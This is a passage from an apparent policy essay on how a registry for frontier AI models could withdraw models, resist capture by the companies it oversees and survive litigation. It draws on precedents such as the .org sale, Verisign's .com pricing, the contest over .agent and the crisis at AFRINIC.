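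A hospital that uses a hosted model to summarise patients' notes can't replace it as easily as a website replaces a certificate. Staff have to test the new model on their own records, rewrite its instructions and watch for new kinds of error. In February 2024 Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, disconnected its systems after a cyberattack. The hospitals' national association surveyed nearly 1,000 of them, and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. Change Healthcare wasn't an AI supplier, but the hospitals similarly relied on an outside service that stopped without warning and had no ready substitute.

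Agents add a difficulty because they may be partway through a task. If an agent loses its model after deleting records from one database but before writing them to another, its owner is worse off than if it had never started. A host could let running tasks finish and refuse new ones, much as calls in progress continued during the Zoom outage while new ones failed. That would be a bad choice for an agent in the middle of an attack, so the order would have to specify whether to let running tasks finish or stop them immediately.

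**Suspending new customers** is the mildest option, and Freenom's halt on new registrations in 2023 is decent evidence that it can work. The halt worked partly because phishers use up names quickly and need more. Someone misusing an AI model can continue from an existing account, so a freeze on new accounts would achieve less. It suits a developer that has failed to file a report or check its customers, because it costs the developer money every day without harming anyone who already relies on the model.

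A registry could freeze updates to a model, similar to what the .desi takeover did for names. A freeze would keep a hospital's tests of the model valid and prevent the developer from adding capabilities during an investigation. It would also block repairs, and a model with a known security flaw gets more dangerous with time. The registry would therefore have to allow safety fixes, and someone would have to decide which updates qualify.

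**Staged withdrawal.** Symantec's certificates are the best precedent. How much notice to give depends on the cost of a day's delay to each side. Let h be the expected harm from leaving the model running for one more day, and let Lᵢ be what customer i loses each day without a replacement. Another day's notice is worth giving as long as

Σ Lᵢ > h

where the sum covers the customers who have not yet switched.

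In an invented example, 1,000 firms would each lose $10,000 a day and need two weeks to switch, while 20 hospitals would each lose $200,000 a day and need 90 days. If h is $5 million a day, delay is worthwhile for the first two weeks, when it saves $14 million a day. After that it saves only the hospitals' $4 million a day, which is less than h, so a single deadline should fall on day 14. But if the hospitals account for only 1% of the harm, serving them alone risks $50,000 a day and saves $4 million, so they should keep the model for the full 90 days. Different deadlines for different customers can therefore be much better than any common one. Nobody can estimate h well for a model that might help to make a biological weapon, so the safer course there is to cut everyone off and compensate the hospitals.

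Another company could act as caretaker and run the model for existing customers after its developer lost permission or went bankrupt. The large cloud providers already host several developers' models, so they could do this at short notice, and Windsurf's experience shows that customers would use them. A caretaker helps when the problem is with the developer, but not when the model itself is dangerous, because the same model would still be running.

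A caretaker arrangement would also be harder to set up than ICANN's version. The caretaker would need the weights, thousands of chips and people who understand the safeguards. A developer that serves its model only from its own data centres would have to deposit a copy of the weights elsewhere, as registrars deposit customer records. Each deposit would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and no registry could revoke a stolen copy. Many hospitals would find it simpler to keep a second model tested and ready, perhaps an open-weight one on their own machines.

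## Capture by those with most at stake

If an official can decide whether a developer may sell its model and how long a hospital may keep using it, companies will try hard to influence that official, and those with the most to lose will try hardest.

A registry is captured when someone controls its decisions and has different interests from the people the registry exists to serve. Influence short of control is often useful. For example, ICANN makes better rules when it listens to registrars who warn that a rule would take innocent customers offline. A decision that suits a company is evidence of capture only if it harms the people the registry serves and the registry could not realistically have refused.

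Companies can gain that much control in several ways. A company that provides much of a registry's income can threaten to stop paying. One that employs most of the experts can end up writing the rules because nobody else understands them well enough. An investor can buy the organisation that keeps the records. A registry's allies can also make complaints so slow and expensive that opponents give up.

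Those with most at stake can also capture a registry through its votes, especially when few members take part. At the May 2025 meeting of RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe, 1,039 of 19,713 eligible members voted (5.3%), according to CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*. A majority would have needed only 520 votes, or 2.6% of eligible members. Lu Heng, who wrote the article, runs LARUS, a company with a commercial interest in IP addresses, and wants registries to keep records without judging how holders use them. That would suit his business, but the low turnout is still a weakness, and AFRINIC's disputed elections show that companies will fight over such votes.

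### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the internet, agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry (PIR), which runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). The Internet Society was the seller, although Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, recalls fighting "ICANN's attempt to sell the .org registry". ICANN's only power over the sale came from a clause in the .org contract requiring its written consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold.

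The Internet Society had a reasonable financial motive, since the sale would have given it an endowment of about $1 billion, 21 times what PIR paid it in 2018. But SiliconANGLE reported that nearly 900 organisations, including NPR and the Wikimedia Foundation, signed a letter against it. California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, urged ICANN to reject the sale.

ICANN's board refused on 30 April 2020, and *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives its reasons. PIR would have become a for-profit company with a $360 million debt, nearly four times its annual revenue, and the loan would have benefited the seller and the investors rather than .org. Ethos had never run a registry, and PIR would not disclose how much of the company each investor would own. PIR told ICANN that its loan terms would limit payouts to the owners, and Ethos said it planned to invest for 10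 years, but the board could not be sure this would stop the owners from draining PIR of money or selling it early.

Ethos had offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on free expression and users' data. But PIR's board would have had to approve the council's members. ICANN feared that the council "could become captured by or beholden to" the owners' interests, and it did not want to be responsible for enforcing the arrangement.

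Ethos called the refusal a dangerous precedent. The board had already said that it had no general objection to for-profit registries or private equity, but a future buyer would still find it hard to predict what ICANN would accept. The board also said the attorney general's letter was only one factor, and it is hard to know whether ICANN would have refused without it.

The proposed sale of the .org registry would probably have led to capture. Charities that have printed a .org name on their leaflets can't easily switch to another, so the new owners could have profited by raising prices without losing many customers. If a private operator runs an AI registry, its contract should require consent for a change of ownership, and someone other than the operator should choose any council that supervises it.

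### The price of a .com name

Verisign runs .com under one agreement with ICANN and another with the US government. Since November it has charged registrars $10.97 a year for each name, up from $10.26, according to Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026). The government agreement froze the price at $7.85 from 2012 until 2018, when the Trump administration amended the agreement. The government's stated aims were flexible, market-based pricing and less regulation, according to CircleID's *U.S. Government Extends Its Cooperative Agreement With Verisign* (2018).

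Verisign may now raise the price by up to 7% in each of the last four years of a six-year term. Domain Incite reports that the current term runs until 30 November 2030. If Verisign takes every increase, the price will reach

$10.26 × 1.07⁴ ≈ $13.45

The first of these increases, 71 cents, is worth about $113 million a year on 159 million names. The American Economic Liberties Project's *A Call for .Com-petition* estimated that at the old price of $10.26, Verisign made a profit of $6.73 per name, or 66% of the price. The group, which campaigns against monopolies, also points out that the 2018 amendment ended the government's right to invite competing bids to run .com.

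The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which oversees the agreement, tried to lower the price. In August 2024, its head announced that Verisign had agreed to talks (Davidson, 2024). In November, NTIA's *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) said that lower prices would be best for the public but that the terms could change only if both sides agreed. The agreement was renewed without a price cut. It renews automatically every six years unless NTIA gives notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden to Renew .Com Contract With Verisign Amid Pricing Scrutiny* (2024). Giving notice would have been risky because the agreement also sets the price cap.

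ICANN also benefits from .com. When ICANN agreed in 2020 to let Verisign use the new price limits, Verisign separately promised ICANN $20 million over five years for work on internet security. The renewed contract that Verisign (2024) reported to investors lets ICANN's fee rise with US inflation. ICANN says it is not a price regulator and leaves pricing to the US government.

Verisign's defenders can point to its reliability, which Davidson praised in the same letter, and to the hundreds of other domain endings available to a new business. An established business has much less choice, because changing its domain name would break old links and email addresses. NTIA knew what would serve the public but could not do it without Verisign's consent, which is close to capture. The government openly gave up much of its power in 2018, so there is no need to suspect bribery.

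Verisign also ran .org until ICANN held a competition in 2002 and transferred the domain to PIR. A registry can therefore change operators without disrupting its customers, as long as someone keeps the right to hold another competition.

### Reviews that claimants won

People who think ICANN has broken its own rules can ask an outside panel for an Independent Review. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published on CircleID, Sophia Bekele argues that this process costs millions of dollars in legal fees and often gives winners nothing. She has a personal stake, since she founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied unsuccessfully for .africa. Her five examples are listed below, each with ICANN's side or the later outcome.

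| Dispute | Bekele's account | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| .africa | Her organisation won its review, but no court heard its evidence of misconduct | ICANN resumed the evaluation, and the application failed for lack of support from African governments |
| .amazon | The dispute took years and ended only after political intervention | Amazon won its review in 2017 and now runs the ending |
| .inc, .llc and .llp | Dot Registry won its review and $235,000 in fees but none of the endings | The panel faulted the board's conduct without deciding that Dot Registry deserved priority |
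| Price caps on .org and other endings | Namecheap won on transparency, but the contracts stayed the same | The panel recommended that ICANN reconsider price caps but did not restore them |
| .persiangulf | The case collapsed after 11 years because the claimant no longer legally existed | This seems to combine two cases, since the Gulf Cooperation Council won its review over .persiangulf in 2016 and a dissolved Bahraini company had sought .gcc |

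The outcomes are more mixed than Bekele suggests. Amazon got the .amazon domain, and .persiangulf, which the Gulf states opposed, has never been in use. Her criticism is stronger for the other three disputes, in which a panel found fault with ICANN but the claimant gained little beyond an award of costs or another evaluation.

ICANN can reasonably answer that a review checks whether its board followed the rules. If a panel awarded an ending to the claimant, the claimant would skip tests that rival applicants had to pass. But applicants for new endings also had to give up their right to sue ICANN. Bekele's organisation told the review panel that it had no other forum, then sued in California after losing the second evaluation. The courts held it to its earlier position and rejected the case. Applicants who can't sue need a review panel that can order more than another evaluation.

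None of this proves that anyone captured ICANN. It does show how exhaustion could protect a registry that had been captured. Let w be the chance of winning a review, r the chance that winning changes the outcome, B the value of that change and L the legal cost. A challenge is worth making if

w × r × B > L

Suppose w is 50%, r is 40% and L is $2 million. A small company with $5 million at stake can expect to gain $1 million, which is less than L, so it gives up. A frontier developer with $500 million at stake can expect to gain $100 million, so it goes ahead. Expensive reviews are therefore useful mainly to the companies that already have the most influence.

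### Thirteen applications for .agent

The contest over .agent is a test of who gets to run a registry for AI. On 7 October ICANN revealed 13 applicants for the ending, as CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* reported. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among them. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* also lists an entity that gives Alibaba Cloud as its website, several companies that run many endings, and a community applicant called Open Agent Registry. There may now be fewer applicants for .agent, because ICANN let applicants across the whole round switch to replacement names, and they did so for 152 applications.

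OpenAI has also applied for .model, .agi and .mcp. The last matches the initials of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, but Anthropic applied only for .anthropic and .claude.

Open Agent Registry, Inc. is the legal applicant behind the Agent Community Foundation, which Dyson advises. She says she supports the foundation as an advocate and has no financial interest in it. She argues that an AI agent is hard to punish because people can copy or alter it and it doesn't fear prison, so the law has to reach a person or company behind it. This matters more for agents than for ordinary websites, because agents negotiate and make purchases. She therefore wants each holder of a .agent name to identify itself, be open about its agents and carry liability insurance.

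Dyson also thinks companies that profit from agents should not set the rules for them. She would leave the rules to knowledgeable people without a conflict of interest. She compares the registry to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes public companies disclose information and submit to audits.

The comparison with the SEC overstates .agent's authority, since public companies must obey the SEC, while using .agent would be voluntary. The registry would also cover agents, not models, so it would not record a frontier model that a developer used internally or released as open weights.

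### How a community applicant could win

ICANN gives community applicants a chance to avoid an auction, which the foundation couldn't afford to win against OpenAI or Google. The price would likely be similar to that of .app, which also drew 13 applications in the last round, in 2012. Google later bought it at auction for about $25 million.

ICANN's *Community Priority Evaluation (CPE) Vendor Evaluation Guide* (2026) sets out the scoring:

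| Test | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| An organised, established community | 6 |
| A close link between the community and the name | 4 |
| Suitable rules for who can register and which names they can choose | 2 |
| Support from the community and little serious opposition | 4 |

An applicant needs 12 of the 16 points, down from 14 in the 2012 round. If only one community applicant passes, it wins. If several pass, they bid against one another, and if none does, every applicant can bid. ICANN's *How are the finalized contention sets resolved?* (2026) rules out private auctions, so rivals can't pay one another to withdraw. The evaluation costs $50,000 to $80,000, according to Agent Community's *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*, on top of a $227,000 application fee.

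Even if the foundation gets full marks for the name and its rules, it still needs six of the ten points for an established community and its support, which could be difficult. Balázs Nemethi, the foundation's founder, reports nearly 30,000 members in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (2026), but the community began only in January 2025. Large developers could also argue that the builders of the most popular agents oppose its plan. Anyone can comment until 16 March 2027, and some parties can file formal objections, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*.

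ICANN has a financial interest in the result, because it would receive the proceeds of an auction, and there would be no auction if the community applicant won. An outside firm does the scoring, which is a sensible precaution.

A community registry could also be captured after it wins. Dyson quotes Nemethi as saying that joining takes less than a minute. If membership carries a vote, a large company could enrol thousands of employees, so the foundation would need to limit how many votes one employer can control. Some of the foundation's supporters already have competing interests. Dyson lists Alibaba Cloud as a supporter, but a rival applicant gives Alibaba Cloud's website as its own.

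### What a commercial winner could control

An agent can use a .com name or none at all, so Nemethi overstates the risk when he warns that a commercial winner would probably control "the naming layer for every AI agent on the internet". His own organisation accepts that any domain holder could meet its standard for a verified agent (Agent Community, 2026).

A winner would still have considerable power inside .agent. It could set the price, decide what proof of identity to require, keep valuable names for later sale and suspend agents that broke its rules. ICANN does not cap prices for new endings, though a registry must give six months' notice before it raises renewal fees. If customers came to expect a .agent name as a sign of trust, losing it would hurt a rival's agent. The operator could also see some of the lookups for its competitors' agents and might infer which ones were growing.

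ICANN's rules limit some of this power. A registry must treat accredited registrars equally, and the winner can't reserve a generic word such as .agent for its own use, so OpenAI couldn't keep every name for itself. A more likely problem than shutting out competitors is that OpenAI could choose weak rules that make registration cheap and verification nearly meaningless. The foundation says it filed its accountability rules as proposed contract terms, so ICANN could enforce them if the foundation won.

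### A few payers with most of the expertise

An AI registry would depend on a few companies for its funding. ICANN also does to some extent, although it collects fees from thousands of registries and registrars. ICANN (2024) reports that .com brought in about $38 million in the 2024 fiscal year, 44% of what it received from all registries.

Economists measure this kind of concentration by squaring each payer's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal payers that would be just as concentrated:

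N = 1 ÷ Σ sᵢ²

Verisign pays 44% of ICANN's registry fees, so N, the effective number of payers, can't exceed about 5.2 (1 ÷ 0.44²). An AI registry funded equally by five developers would have an N of 5. If it charged by revenue and their shares were 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, N would fall to about 3.5. Registrars' fees make ICANN's total income more diverse, but .com still contributes roughly a quarter of it.

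ICANN can tolerate this because Verisign can't credibly threaten to leave the shared root. A frontier developer could threaten to keep a new model out of a state or country, and officials who want the investment might take the threat seriously.

A bigger difference is who has the expertise. Thousands of engineers, academics and network operators understand the domain name system without working for Verisign, and researchers such as Rose and Aaron can measure abuse from outside. The people who know most about training a frontier model mostly work for the developers, which also hold the test results and logs. A registry might use the developers' own models to check their filings, since those models would be the most capable tools available.

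Independent advice is hard to find, even for a project that insists on it, because people who understand agents well often also earn money from them. According to Agent Community, the foundation's advisers include Tim O'Reilly, who helped write the 2023 proposal for a national registry of large models, and Illia Polosukhin, who co-founded the technology company NEAR Protocol. NEAR AI, a related business, endorsed the application. This doesn't make Polosukhin's advice bad.

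### Limiting the payers' control

A legal duty to pay is better than voluntary funding. New York divides its AI office's costs among large developers, so none of them can lawfully punish the office by withholding payment. The developers could still lobby together for a smaller budget. US drug regulation shows the danger. Drug companies pay much of the cost of reviewing medicines, and every five years they take part in negotiating those fees and the regulator's targets. An AI registry should let its payers comment on the budget but not approve it, unlike ICANN, where registrars vote on their own fees.

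Public funding would remove the developers' direct control over the registry's income, but it would also let politicians cut the budget after an unpopular decision. The best compromise is probably a compulsory levy paid into a public fund, with the budget set for several years and a reserve large enough to keep the registry running through a dispute. Developers could easily afford the levy, since ten of them funding an annual budget of $20 million would pay an average of $2 million each, while a single training run can cost hundreds of millions.

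The registry should also separate policy from daily operation, as ICANN partly does for the root zone. For frontier AI, a public body could set the thresholds and duties, while an operator on a fixed contract kept the records. The operator would have less reason to bend the rules if it couldn't write them, and the public body could replace it by holding another competition for the contract. The public body would still need experts, and it would have to pay well, bar its staff from owning developers' shares and make them wait before joining a company they had supervised.

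Binding review is the most useful protection for outsiders. A panel should be able to suspend a decision while it considers a case, order a new decision by different people and set a deadline. If the registry ignored the deadline, the panel should be able to decide the matter itself. This would fix much of what Bekele complains about, but it would also let developers delay an urgent shutdown. To prevent this, the panel could let emergency orders take effect at once and review them within days.

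It would need a different rule for costs, too. Frontier developers can afford their own lawyers, but a researcher who thinks an entry is false or a small company that has lost its registration may not be able to. The registry could pay the panel's fees for these challengers and part of their legal costs when they win. It would then have a financial reason to correct clear mistakes before they reached a panel.

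## The failure of Africa's address registry

AFRINIC, the regional internet registry (RIR) for Africa and the Indian Ocean, tried in 2021 to take back millions of addresses from a holder that could afford a long legal fight. AFRINIC is a private company in Mauritius, so the fight has taken place mostly in Mauritian courts, and it isn't over.

In 2019 an independent researcher and a South African news site traced large blocks of African addresses to companies linked to one of AFRINIC's earliest employees. The registry's own audit, published in January 2021, concluded that someone had taken about 2.4 million addresses from its pool without authority, and that records for about 1.8 million older addresses also looked compromised. A registry's essential job is to keep records that people can trust, and an insider had apparently been able to alter AFRINIC's for years.

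### Cloud Innovation's four blocks

AFRINIC itself issued Cloud Innovation's addresses, so they were not part of the theft. The company is registered in Seychelles and belongs to Lu Heng, who also runs LARUS. It received its first block in July 2013 and three more over the next three years, totaling 6,291,456 addresses, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. These probably make up most of the 7.5 million addresses registered in Seychelles.

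AFRINIC had charged only membership fees for the four blocks. Addresses sold for less than $10 each before 2016, so the blocks would have been worth at most $63 million then. At late-2021 prices, they were worth between $283 million and $377 million.

Cloud leased many of the addresses to customers outside Africa, including Chinese firms. In 2021 AFRINIC moved to end Cloud's membership and reclaim the blocks. AFRINIC argues that, under its contract, a holder has a conditional right of use, and that Cloud broke the agreement by using the blocks for something other than the need it had described to get them. ICANN (2025) backs this position and says it recognised AFRINIC to distribute addresses for use in its own region. Cloud replies that it acquired the blocks legitimately and may keep them, and that its agreement does not confine them to Africa.

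Some evidence supports AFRINIC on the facts. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* reports that the data company IPinfo detected 461,393 AFRINIC addresses outside the region in October 2026, and that 375,808 of them (81%) were in Cloud's blocks. But those are only 6% of Cloud's holding, so the measurement shows little about where the rest are used. It also can't settle what the contract allows, and no court has given a final ruling on that.

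The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech group that Mueller helped to found, thinks AFRINIC was wrong to try to take back Cloud's addresses. It calls Cloud's legal tactics "unethical and excessive", but considers AFRINIC's willingness to put a company out of business over where it used its addresses just as destructive. Address markets move blocks between continents all the time, and a registry can't repossess numbers as a lender repossesses a car, because old customers may go on using them for a while. These are good reasons to doubt that the fight was worth having, but weaker reasons to doubt that a registry should be able to enforce its conditions, since a condition that only small holders have to obey achieves little.

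### Twenty-six cases in nine months

AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists about 95 proceedings between June 2020 and June 2026. Cloud brought 26 of them between March and December 2021, counting appeals and requests to suspend rulings. By AFRINIC's account, 20 of the 26 have ended in a decision against Cloud or a withdrawal, and the other six remain open.

Cloud's court losses did it little harm. In March 2021 it obtained an injunction that protected its addresses. AFRINIC won the judgment on 7 July, but eight days later, with an appeal pending, it promised to keep obeying the injunction. Cloud also lost the appeal, but by then it had other cases running, and in December it obtained another injunction.

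On 23 July 2021, a judge issued the most damaging order, which provisionally allowed Cloud to attach AFRINIC's money at two Mauritian banks. An attachment freezes funds so that a claimant can collect them if it wins. The court declared the attachment void twelve weeks later, on 15 October. Before then, Cloud had also asked to seize all 6.9 million of AFRINIC's unused addresses, which the court refused within four days. The court also rejected a later request to freeze up to $10 million and leave AFRINIC $100,000 a month for essential expenses.

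Cloud's main petition, filed in May 2021, seeks $1.8 billion in compensation, or $286 for each address it holds, nearly five times the highest market price. Five years later, AFRINIC's list still showed the petition awaiting a hearing date.

Delay can pay a holder even if it expects to lose. Let R be its monthly income from the disputed entry and L its monthly legal costs. As long as it keeps the entry during the case, each extra month is worth

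R − L

whatever the final ruling. If a company leased out half of a holding like Cloud's at 40 cents per address, R would be about $1.26 million a month, or $75 million over five years. The 40 cents and the half are assumptions, but legal bills would have to be enormous to use up that much. The registry earns nothing extra from a delay and still has to pay its lawyers.

### From a missing board to a receiver

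For much of this time, AFRINIC has had to defend itself without proper leadership. It had no board from 2022, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025), which blames Lu's lawsuits for preventing elections. ISPA, the South African internet providers' association, says in *AFRINIC Crisis* that from 2023 the registry lacked both a functioning board and a chief executive.

Cloud asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who runs an organisation under the court's authority. The court appointed one on 12 September 2023 to protect AFRINIC's assets and organise an election. AFRINIC appealed and lost on 15 October 2024. The ruling restored the original order and allowed two months to hold the election (NRO, 2024). No election took place during the appeal or in those two months. In February 2025 Cloud applied for a different receiver, and Gowtamsingh Dabee, an accountant, took over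 two days later.

Dabee scheduled an election for June 2025. The committee that chose the candidates included British barristers and nobody from AFRINIC's region. Members then discovered that the Mauritian company register listed Cloud as a "registered member" of AFRINIC. The network operators who hold addresses are "resource members" and vote for the board, but registered members have powers under company law that normally belong to AFRINIC's directors. A judge later attributed the mistake to the government's company registrar, not to AFRINIC.

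ICANN and a Tanzanian providers' association went to court to change the election arrangements, but the judge rejected both challenges on 19 June. She held that ICANN had no standing to bring its application, so the body that had recognised AFRINIC as a registry couldn't get a Mauritian court to consider its main request. She also criticised ICANN for hindering the formation of a new board. ICANN still claimed a victory, because the receiver had to tell members that the registration was an error.

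Each member could carry only five proxies in the election, but the organisers accepted unlimited powers of attorney at the in-person session, and at least one was unauthorised. The receiver suspended the election, resumed it hours later without notice and then annulled it. He told members that he was suspicious of several powers of attorney but couldn't formally report the extent of the irregularities.

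ICANN also warned members about a news outlet funded by Cloud's chief executive. The outlet had called itself unbiased while publishing more than 50 articles about AFRINIC in two weeks. It had also urged members to organise their election activity through a society that also has ties to him.

### A new board and a petition to close the registry

The court gave the receiver until 30 September to hold another election, according to ISPA (2025). On 9 July Cloud petitioned to wind up AFRINIC, which would dissolve the company. Cloud wanted to choose the liquidator, according to AFRINIC's *Communiqué* (2025). Cloud argued that after the failed election only liquidation and a court-supervised handover could protect the networks that rely on the registry.

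ICANN called this the latest attempt by a single member to gain control for its own commercial interests. ICANN argues that the addresses AFRINIC distributes are not legally AFRINIC's assets, so nobody may use them for the benefit of one creditor or member. This matters in a winding-up because a liquidator normally sells a company's assets. ISPA feared that liquidation could still put the unassigned addresses at risk or tie them up in litigation.

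Cloud and the Tanzanian providers' association each asked the court to stop the second election, but the court refused both requests. Mauritius's Electoral Commissioner supervised the vote in September 2025, and members elected all eight directors. Cloud has challenged that result too and asked the courts to recognise the results of the annulled election.

The new board has restored much of AFRINIC's normal work. It ratified a policy on address transfers, though a company called Skyconnect sued over it in March 2026. AFRINIC appointed Mike Silber as chief executive in August, according to LACNIC's *Announcements 2026* (2026), and scheduled a public meeting in Cape Town for 18 November to discuss six draft policies. But the receivership hasn't ended. Dabee applied for his discharge on 8 October 2025, and according to CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?* he was still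 the receiver a year later.

In May 2026 the court let ICANN join the winding-up case as a party, less than a year after another judge found that ICANN had no standing over the election. On the same day, according to AFRINIC (2026), the court issued an interim order against Cloud because its affiliate Larus had claimed that the court had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses.

The petition is still undecided. CircleID reports that the court reinstated it over objections from AFRINIC and ICANN, after Cloud's lawyer explained an earlier absence, and that it should return to court in February 2027. The article attributes that date to an unnamed judge and other local sources, not to a published order. Emmanuel Vitus, who wrote the article, has defended Smart Africa, an intergovernmental group that wants a role in supervising AFRINIC.

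The dispute over the company register has resumed. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) describes a new entry for Cloud dated 9 October 2026. The receiver demanded on 29 October that the registrar remove the entry. Cloud relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 that directed the registrar to add it as a member, while AFRINIC relies on a ruling of 19 June 2025 in which the judge described Cloud as simply a resource member. If Cloud's reading is right, a company that AFRINIC once tried to expel could have a legal say in who AFRINIC's directors are.

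### What stopped and what kept running

Africa's networks stayed online. Their traffic doesn't pass through AFRINIC, and its staff kept the records and daily operations going for three years without a board, as the NRO (2025) acknowledged.

AFRINIC could no longer do work that needed somebody with authority. It couldn't elect directors or appoint a chief executive. It also couldn't make new policy, so members that needed a new rule had to wait. Nor could it enforce its decision against Cloud, which kept its addresses throughout. An existing holder with no changes to make might hardly have noticed the crisis.

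Outsiders could not be sure how close AFRINIC's operations were to failing. In June 2025 ICANN asked about AFRINIC's backups. The receiver said he was looking into it, but three weeks later ICANN had received no further answer. ICANN had also asked whether an independent party held copies of the registration data. If AFRINIC's systems had failed that month, a replacement might have had to reconstruct the record from public copies.

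### A policy for starting registries but not for ending them

ICANN could do little more than write letters and go to court. It had recognised AFRINIC under Internet Coordination Policy 2 (ICP-2), a June 2001 document that set out criteria for new RIRs, including support from their region. ICP-2 contained no procedure for removing a registry that later failed or for moving its work to another organisation.

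In October 2023, a few weeks after the court appointed the first receiver, the heads of the five RIRs asked their Address Council to strengthen the policy and review the procedures for checking whether registries still complied with it. Those procedures were in place when AFRINIC's June 2025 election collapsed. ICANN warned that it might open a compliance review, but a finding of non-compliance would not have provided a new operator.

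The proposed replacement applies throughout a registry's existence. The final draft by the NRO's Address Council lists 18 continuing duties. An RIR must be a nonprofit, be funded by neutrally administered fees and let any address holder join. Its members must elect most of its board, and its rules must prevent one person or group of related companies from controlling it. It must also give members a fair way to enforce their rights and regularly share enough data for an emergency operator to take over.

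| Step | Who can start it | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Automatic | ICANN or a firm it uses | At least every five years |
| Compliance review | Most of the other RIRs, the RIR itself, ICANN, or 15% of members or 1,000, whichever is fewer | ICANN | Two per requester between audits |
| Emergency operator | The RIR itself, or ICANN with two-thirds of the other RIRs | The same parties | 90 days, renewable |
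| Derecognition | Any RIR, ICANN, or 25% of members or 2,000, whichever is fewer | ICANN, if two-thirds of the other RIRs agree | Only after a chance to fix the problem |

Derecognition withdraws a regional registry's status. It requires the support of two-thirds of the other four registries, which means three, so any two could block it. ICANN and the regional registries would first have to write a rehabilitation plan and give the failing registry time to carry it out. If rehabilitation failed and ICANN approved derecognition, the registry would have to transfer its services to a successor under a published plan.

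Members could reach the thresholds fairly easily at AFRINIC. It has a little over 2,000 resource members, so about 300 would be enough to request a review and about 500 to propose derecognition. Each company counts once, however many votes it has. A well-funded litigant could still collect signatures, much as people collected powers of attorney in 2025, but it would then have to persuade three other registries and ICANN. At RIPE NCC, the European registry, a proposal would need 2,000 members, almost twice as many as voted at its May 2025 meeting.

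### Would the draft have saved AFRINIC?

It would probably have helped with the missing board. Other registries could have requested a review in 2022, when an elected board plainly no longer controlled AFRINIC. ICANN could have set a timetable for elections and asked about the backups years earlier.

The emergency operator might not have helped, because it can step in only when a registry can't adequately provide its services, and AFRINIC's staff went on providing most of them. The draft also has no provision for a court forbidding the remedy. A regional internet registry (RIR) must still have its legal home and headquarters inside its own region, and a derecognised one must take "all necessary actions" to hand over its work. But if a Mauritian court ordered AFRINIC's receiver not to release the data, he would presumably obey the court.

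A successor could get around this only if the rest of the internet cooperated. IANA and the other four registries would have to treat its records as official. Networks that check signed routes use software that comes with a key for each of the five RIRs, and if the successor didn't have AFRINIC's key, those networks would need to install a new one. They could all do this without permission from Mauritius, but it would be slow, and for a time some networks would trust the old registry and others the new one. The draft's most valuable protection is therefore the copies of data it requires, provided that an RIR makes them before a court can stop it.

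### Objections and adoption

The drafters had trouble agreeing on how much to leave to each region. At ICANN's March 2026 meeting, participants wanted consistent rules worldwide but also room for regional differences, according to the NRO. The final version lets ICANN and the RIRs agree on minimum requirements, and each registry chooses how to meet them. Governments sent questions about the draft, and the Address Council answered in writing.

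Another difficulty is that registries would judge one another. The Internet Governance Project calls the NRO an "official cartel" of the existing RIRs. Four of them would advise on the fifth, and would have to declare their interests in the result. ICANN may exclude a conflicted RIR's opposition from the two-thirds count when a new registry applies, but the draft has no such rule for derecognition. Independent reviewers could have reduced the problem. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Consultation Status Report Q1 2026* (2026) still listed a third-party review of applications as an open issue, but the final draft leaves assessments with the registries and ICANN.

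Other changes respond to fears of misuse. If a registry has been cleared of a complaint or has fixed the fault, nobody can reopen the same complaint within a year. The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* also bars anyone from amending the rules while an emergency operator is at work or a derecognition proposal is pending, which would stop the parties from changing them during a dispute.

ARIN's *ASO AC Delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026) reports that the Address Council delivered the draft to the NRO's Executive Council on 28 July 2026. The NRO published it on 1 September with no date for adoption and said that the Executive Council would announce any further chance to comment. The policy meant to replace ICP-2 is still a draft more than five years after AFRINIC's accounts were frozen.

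### An AI registry in the same position

A private AI registry would also have to be incorporated in some country, and that country's courts could freeze its money, suspend its board or forbid it to delete an entry. Having members or funders in many countries would not protect it, since AFRINIC served more than 50 countries and one country's judges still decided who could run it.

The difference in resources between an AI registry and a developer would be much larger than in the African case. Suppose a registry with a budget of $20 million a year tried to revoke the entry of a model that earned $100 million a month after costs. An injunction that delayed the revocation by one month would be worth five times the registry's annual budget to the developer. Even a registry with a strong case might prefer to settle.

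A government office such as New York's DIGIT is safer in some ways, because a developer can't ask a judge to liquidate it or replace its head with a receiver. But courts can still suspend its orders, and its authority ends at the state's borders. An agency created by treaty could have immunity from national courts, as international organisations commonly do, but governments would first have to agree on the treaty.

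A private registry could at least prepare for a lawsuit. It could keep a current copy of its records with an independent operator in another country, and arrange in advance for cloud providers and large customers to accept that operator's entries if a court halted the original registry. It would also need a reserve for legal costs, and contracts that send disputes to arbitration with a short deadline and state whether a revoked entry stays in force during an appeal.

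An AI registry should also write its conditions precisely before entries become valuable. AFRINIC and Cloud are still arguing about what Cloud agreed to between 2013 and 2016, when addresses were cheap. If an AI registry accepted a small developer on vague terms, it could have to enforce them a few years later, when that developer had become one of the richest companies in the world.

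## Government pressure on a global registry

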